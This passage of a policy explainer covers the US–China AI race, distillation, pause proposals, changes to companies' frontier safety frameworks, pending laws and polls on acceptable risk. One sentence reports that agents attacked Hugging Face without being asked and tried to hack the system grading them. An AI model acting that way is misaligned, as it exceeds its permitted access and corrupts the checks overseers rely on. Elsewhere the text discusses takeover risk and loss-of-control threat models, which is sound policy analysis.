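Stopping distillation would matter more. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk also points out that American companies can hide a model's reasoning more easily than its actions. Customers who use a model to write software can see each file it edits and each test it runs, and Chinese companies can train on those actions.

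### What would more time buy?

Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the risk of AI takeover, puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%. He thinks the risk would still be about 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead of everyone else and used that time to be careful. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he gives no number and doesn't expect anyone to get such a lead.

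These are guesses, and they concern a company's lead over all its rivals, including American ones. OpenAI and Google are much closer behind Anthropic than any Chinese company is, so even if the United States were two years ahead of China, Anthropic couldn't safely assume it had two years. The American companies would all have to slow down together, by agreement or by law.

They would also have to be willing to use up the lead, and it is unclear what would persuade them to. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that the implied one was "the larger, the better". Each new worry about China's engineers, power stations or data then becomes a reason to wait for a bigger lead. Qian thinks most of these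 worries are overblown. For example, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Greenblatt suggests that American companies could use only as much computing power to develop new capabilities as China can, and put the rest into safety research. With a 16-fold advantage in computing power, that would leave about 94% of it for safety. He sees two problems. Once AI systems do the research, progress may be so fast that even a tenfold cut in computing power gains little time. And the companies' security is poor enough that a capable government could steal their models, which might erase the lead overnight.

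Anthropic's own delay suggests that a single company can achieve little by waiting. On 30 November 2026 it said it would wait at least six weeks before starting the main training run for its next model. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate comes from a model, so it could be well off. But if it is roughly right, the delay will add almost no time for safety work and will do little to help China catch up.

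### How a delay can cost less than its length

If all the American companies stopped improving their models for six months, China might gain less than six months on them, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy during that time. The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk instead compares them to a cyclist riding close behind another to save energy, because distillation is only part of what they gain by following. They can also wait for training data to get cheaper and learn which research ideas worked.

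Based on IFP's figures, China would be 13 months behind the United States without copying. The table gives a rough illustration of the gap after an American pause under different assumptions about what copying can do, if China's own research continues at its present pace.

| Length of the American pause | Copying always recovers half the gap | Copying recovers up to 6.5 months | China can no longer copy |
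|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 3.5 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 months | none | 1 month |

A six-month pause shortens the United States' lead by only three months in the first case and by the full six in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. But copying can't take a company past the model it copies, so in every column China gets ahead only if the pause lasts more than 13 months. Stopping distillation before the pause would make the pause safer still, although each month of pause would then shorten the lead by a full month.

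The weakest assumption is that China's research would continue at its present pace. It might slow down, because Chinese companies also depend on American ideas that have nothing to do with distillation. But it might speed up a great deal if their AI systems became good enough to do most of the research, and 13 months would be a large overestimate.

A milder way to slow down is to limit how much computing power companies may use. If American companies halved their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, which at IFP's rate would cut the 13 months by about three. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would eliminate much of the American lead but probably not all of it.

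Companies could also finish their models on time and release them later. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the real gap might not shrink, even though public rankings would show China catching up. The delay would give testers more time to find ways that criminals could misuse a model. It would do much less to prevent loss of control if the danger comes from systems that companies use internally to build the next ones, as Christiano fears.

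### What the two governments say

Neither government wants to slow down. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed pacing AI development, President Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the United States would "lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots". CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports all three statements. Cruz's preference makes sense only if the robots follow orders, because it hardly matters who built robots that nobody controls.

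David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. His estimate matches the measurements fairly well. But it doesn't follow that every month of delay shortens the lead by a month, or that losing one month out of nine would change who wins.

China's leaders talk more about the danger. Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI, and said in July that countries must work together to keep it "always under human control". But his government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government regards a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei by complaining about "narratives of threat". The state-run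 Global Times accused the Americans of trying to preserve their "monopolistic hegemony" in technology, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

China's suspicion is understandable. Amodei had asked democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. To Beijing, this looks like a plan in which China gets fewer chips now in return for American caution later. Greenblatt similarly objects to suggestions that democracies should use AI to overpower authoritarian states, because such talk encourages those states to race harder.

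Xi gave up nothing by issuing his warnings, so they are weak evidence that China would hold back. They do suggest that the Chinese government is aware of the problem. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that each country could reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Neither would have to trust the other or slow down very much.

### Do safety rules cost much of the lead?

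In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that the safety laws under discussion would cost almost nothing. Politicians often talk as if any safety law were a pause, but the two he mainly considers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have large developers publish their safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. If a company spent $25 million on the same work and $25 billion on training a large model, testing would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that 1% was more realistic once he included staff time and delays. He adds another 1% for stricter laws that might come later, such as outside audits.

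Alexander estimates the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, which he takes to be a lead of one or two years. Making training 2% more expensive reduces the advantage to about 9.8 to one, which shortens the lead by three to six days.

He contrasts this with selling advanced chips to China, which some opponents of safety laws supported. He cites an IFP projection that large sales could cut the American advantage in new computing power to about 1.7:1. If the overall advantage fell from 10:1 to 1.7:1, the same conversion implies that the American lead would shrink by nine to 18 months. Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to consider applications to sell China the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, under certain conditions.

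Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but disputes the 2% figure. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but they slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. Compliance changes what people try, how long they wait for approval and who wants to work there. If safety rules made research 10% slower, American companies would lose more than a month of progress each year, rather than a few days.

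This is a fair criticism, and nobody has measured the effect in AI companies. Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is ten times too low and that there are ten such rules. If each rule made training 10% more expensive, the total cost would rise to 2.6 times the original, and the US would lose five to ten months, about its whole lead. One of his readers adds that some safety advocates want to cap the size of training runs, which would slow companies far more than a 1% increase in training costs.

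Safety rules can also help the country that adopts them. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect their models from theft, and precautions against an AI escaping a data center also make it harder for spies to break in. Chip-tracking technology would help inspectors verify a pause and, in the meantime, make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that a small accident could frighten politicians into passing much heavier rules, so avoiding one may be worth a 1% cost.

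The case against any delay is strongest if recursive self-improvement gives whoever starts first a permanent lead. Strange Loop Canon grants that every month would then matter in a close race. A commenter there disagrees, arguing that a company a million times ahead in capability might still be only a few months ahead in time. A rival that started later but improved faster could overtake it, the commenter says, unless the leader used its advantage to stop everyone else.

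The answer also depends on whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Alexander thinks it isn't. He says it plans to stay a year or two behind on models and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons, which would be a strange choice for a government that expected superintelligence soon. Strange Loop Canon replies that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, does believe in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government has a record of moving enormous sums quickly when it sees an opportunity. If Alexander is right, an American pause of a few months would carry little risk of losing the race. If China changed course during a longer pause, the United States would need to notice in time to respond.

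## What risk do companies and governments accept now?

No leading AI company has published the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. Most have instead published a frontier safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. Anthropic wrote the first in 2023, and 11 other companies followed (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

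### How a framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Reaching this threshold triggers safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, but don't normally need approval from either.

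Anthropic's policy does not state what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that small groups won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm with the developer's models. But a company could call its safeguards strong at very different levels of risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a pandemic virus with a model's help, and 1% of those who get past the safeguards succeed. If the safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000 of these people, the chance of a man-made pandemic is about 1% a year. If they stop all but 1 in 100,000, it is about 0.01%.

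The threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, but they measure progress rather than danger. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's help has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If training would normally become 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective in the same period.

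Anthropic may be close to that threshold. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. But the threshold concerns overall capabilities, and it compares progress with the pace before AI contributed much. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. There are sensible reasons for this, but the company writes the threshold, measures its own progress toward it and can revise it along the way.

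### What the frameworks leave out

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI assessed all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have scored 54%.

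Some of the lowest scores were for defining a risk tolerance. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others got less than 10%. No company defined a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. None described a process for choosing its tolerance, such as asking the public.

xAI came closer to a number than most. For misuse, it set a threshold of 100 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by weapons of mass destruction. But it didn't state what chance of such an event it would accept, so the threshold can't distinguish a 1 in 10 risk from a 1 in a million risk. It also set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind stated outright that it attached no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to its thresholds for misalignment, which it called exploratory.

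A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues judged only the commitments written in the frameworks. A careful company with a short document would score badly. A company can also do less than it promises, as xAI did when it released its model Grok 4 without the safety results it had promised to share. Nuclear power is a demanding comparison, because that industry has had decades to develop its methods. But a company doesn't need decades of accident data to state whether it would accept a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk. It may prefer not to, because a risk low enough to reassure the public would be hard to demonstrate.

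### What if a rival goes ahead without safeguards?

Several frameworks let a company relax its safety requirements if its competitors have weaker ones. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

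Google DeepMind's clause was broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's commitment to stop also depends on what other models can do. Stelling and colleagues note that it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover a model that is just as dangerous as one already available.

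Under its current policy, Anthropic works the other way round, starting with safeguards it will maintain whatever others do and promising more in certain situations. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards.

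Neither commitment is likely to apply in a close race. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be able to show that nobody else is about to catch up. One careless competitor is enough to keep the other commitment from taking effect. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

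Anthropic used to promise more. In the March 2025 version of its policy, it repeated its commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safety work fell behind.

A footnote made Anthropic's promise weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, in 2023 Anthropic allowed itself an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

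On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the language about pausing. Its main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also turned measures it thinks it can't take on alone, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

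Another reason Anthropic gave for the change was that the old policy gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't passed a threshold, because passing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't. Reaching that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. The new policy has no such threshold. These events support Anthropic's point about incentives, but we would also expect them if the company had loosened a rule just before it started to matter.

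Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He adds that the company could always have revised the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one, and calls the change "massive".

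Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also point out that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a company won't have the same effect if it reports that the risk is too high but carries on regardless. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover models the company uses only internally.

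Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would do little to reduce the total risk while its rivals were close behind. But the same argument applies whether the total risk is 1% or 50%, so it sets no level of risk at which a company should stop, as long as somebody else would continue.

### How the total can rise while everyone passes

Rules that compare a company with its rivals can also let the danger grow slowly. GovAI calls this the "boiling frog" effect. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a new model if it is at most 20% riskier than the other's latest. The first model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each company uses its full allowance, the tenth model after the first has a 0.6% chance and the twentieth has 3.8%, even though both companies followed their rule every time. A fixed limit of 0.5% would have blocked the ninth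 model after the first.

Standards can also collapse all at once. If companies are allowed to match the weakest safeguards in the industry, one developer that drops its safeguards lets all the others do the same.

Lowering safeguards can add risk even when a rival's model is unprotected. The usual defense of doing so is that an attacker could use the rival's model instead, which is reasonable for a terrorist who can choose between equally capable models. But GovAI points out that accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of users, whatever rivals do. Loss of control is more like an accident, because each company's misaligned model adds another chance of losing control.

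Developers also decide which dangers their frameworks cover by comparing new models with existing tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), frameworks are especially valuable where a new model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than just working about as well as existing tools. If those tools include last year's AI models, developers can drop a danger from their frameworks once it becomes common.

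Anthropic has rules that make it harder for the industry's total risk to rise unnoticed, but they don't set a level at which the company must stop. If it considers the total high and relies heavily on the argument that going ahead would add little to it, the board and the Trust must both approve, and the company must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. It also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the company's August report for covering both absolute and marginal risk.

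Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that it could lower the total risk, which goes further than saying that it adds little. A company that believes this about itself will pass any test of marginal risk, however high the absolute risk is.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). In it, he writes that two things had changed his mind over the previous few months. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over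 computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He saw little point in the pause that some people demanded in 2023, because the models were then so weak that studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, before models become critically dangerous, could greatly reduce the risk.

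His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments, because some agreements between competitors might be illegal. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

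Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, all supported the proposal, and that OpenAI also agreed to let in evaluators. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already taken about as strong a position. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

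In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he doesn't say how small they would have to be.

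In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that it couldn't. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. This is a fair question, because the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause they don't join. If Amodei would still refuse, the benefits and his confidence in safety have to justify the remaining risk, and he should say roughly how large he thinks that risk is.

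### Five principles and a six-week delay

The second essay proposes five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks before they start training a frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
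- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that the law would be easy to enforce, because a company could write a risk report that met the requirements but revealed little. He adds that evaluators have so far not received the full access that employees have, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

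The proposed wait is meant to keep humans involved in recursive self-improvement by giving researchers time to examine each new model before it helps to create the next. A ban on release wouldn't ensure this, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build a stronger one. In August, for example, Axios reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release its Model 2, which seemed more powerful than its best public model, but that it wasn't slowing development broadly.

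Anthropic is trying out a shorter version of this rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research if it considers that safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait about five times as long.

Anthropic has delayed the start of its next main training run by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Forecasters expect the delay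 to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

This is a real concession for a company whose rivals are only months behind, but investors didn't seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. The delay also shows that Anthropic thinks slowing down alone is sometimes worthwhile. Amodei says rivals copy good practices because they compete for the same recruits and customers. OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

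### What the public rules require

Amodei's principles would need an act of Congress. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a much weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text.

Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the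 accord as voluntary, and the signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn it into law later.

The four layers would catch a company that neglected its own controls, but might not catch controls that were too weak to begin with, because the auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

The table compares the accord with the main laws and bills. Details of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of the rules appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

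| Rule | Status | What it requires | Could it stop a company from building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Four layers of controls and audits | No |
| EU code of practice | A way to comply with the EU's AI Act | A framework with criteria for acceptable risk | Only if the company fails its own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published framework, with fines for breaking it | No |
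| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Government could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | Government could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
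| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | A pause in advanced AI development | Yes, it forbids superintelligence |

The European code comes closest to making companies reveal how much risk they accept. A company that signs it must define and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if its model meets them. But the company chooses the criteria and may express them as levels of capability, so it can comply without giving a probability. The code is still better than a framework with no criteria, because regulators can ask why the company chose the ones it did.

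SB 53 counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of one. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised on the stock market. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it's unclear what counts as a violation.

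Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document to satisfy the law, separate from their main framework. OpenAI says its main framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and another "for real". If so, the fines presumably apply to the less demanding document.

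The three bills that would create a federal regulator go much further, because they would let someone outside the company refuse permission. The regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept. British nuclear inspectors publish the figures they use, and Congress could require the new regulator to do the same. Timing may matter more at first. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and OpenAI has predicted that it might fully automate AI research that soon.

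Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid building superintelligence however low the risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the ban as permanent, which makes it stricter than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories would lift their prohibition once there was scientific agreement and public support.

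The bill therefore avoids choosing a probability, but it has to define what it forbids. It also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, which a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason argued would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei would let companies use each new model to help build the next one after a wait of 60 to 90 days.

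## What risk would the public accept?

Congress will pass a strict AI law only if enough voters want one, and voters might prefer to take the risk. In Bostrom's models, people who care mainly about living longer should often accept a risk of several percent. If most voters felt that way, a government that insisted on a limit of 1 in a million would probably lose office, and the next one would relax the limit.

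People who want cures could create this kind of pressure. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that six in ten Americans expected AI to improve scientific research. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 35.6% of American adults thought it would be irresponsible not to create AI. Fear of a rival could have the same effect. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a June survey that about four in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI.

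People who don't believe in the danger would see no reason to wait. Voters might also tire of restrictions, because they would notice delayed treatments more readily than a catastrophe that didn't happen. After five uneventful years, many might decide the danger had been exaggerated. Nobody can test that yet, since no country has tried a long pause. There is more evidence about how the promise of cures, competition from rivals and disbelief in the danger affect public opinion, and most of it suggests that the public wants more caution.

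### When people have to choose

The most detailed poll on superintelligence itself comes from Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "superhuman AI" much as this debate describes superintelligence, and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop such AI with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted developers to go ahead in the normal way or as fast as possible.

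The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its president, Tegmark, overstated the result. Hardin quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it counts the 11% who were content with normal business development and the 16% who had no clear position.

Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever the pollsters proposed. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about 73% supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, and 64% supported an immediate pause. Regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause, so at least 64% supported it. More than a third of respondents must have supported both the pharmaceutical and software models.

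A question that forces a choice makes it harder for respondents to agree with everything. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* covers one such poll by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that argues for more caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports another. Three more polls followed within weeks of Coxon's resignation in September 2026: a Politico poll covered in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

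| Poll | Sample | Cautious answer | Faster answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | 50%: use the US lead to enforce safety limits on every country | 23%: build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | about 80%: develop AI carefully to manage risks | about 20%: advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
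| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 48%: pause AI development | 31%: continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | 73%: make sure AI is safe and responsible | 23%: stay ahead of the rest of the world |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | 86%: require independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 9%: oppose this |

Respondents favored caution in every poll. Fox News and Reuters, which don't campaign for AI safety, found even larger majorities for caution than the AI Policy Institute, whose wording might favor its own cause.

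The size of those majorities depends on what caution would involve. Hardly anyone opposes safe and responsible development, and the Reuters/Ipsos question doesn't mention its possible drawbacks. When Politico offered a pause instead, support fell below half. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, leaving almost a third with no opinion.

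Concern about China somewhat weakens Americans' support for limiting AI. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Telling people that limits might let China take the lead reduced support for restrictions, but rapid development remained a minority position. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, but also want to develop it faster than China. The United States can do both as long as its lead is large enough that it can slow down and stay ahead.

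Most Americans don't think their country leads China in AI. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced, while 36% thought China was, although measurements of the two countries' models show that the United States is ahead. If fear of falling behind were enough to make Americans accept much more risk, we would expect to see it already, because more of them think they are behind than ahead. Instead, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Slightly less than half of respondents in the same poll considered competing with China highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

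Many people see curing disease as a good reason to develop AI, but support is weaker when the AI would be superhuman. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans. Only 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to. The comparison is rough, because only the second question mentioned ending death, which some people may dislike. Still, it suggests that many voters would be happy with the narrower medical AI that Bostrom's critics prefer.

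### Nobody has asked for a number

None of these questions measures how much risk people would accept. Someone who would accept a 5% risk of catastrophe and someone who would accept at most 1 in a million could both choose "safe and responsible". No large survey appears to have asked people for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, so there is no public median to compare with Russell's limit or Bostrom's.

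In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this, and 26% saw a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause wouldn't work, and "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another. Even so, their answers suggest that not all of them required the risk to be negligible.

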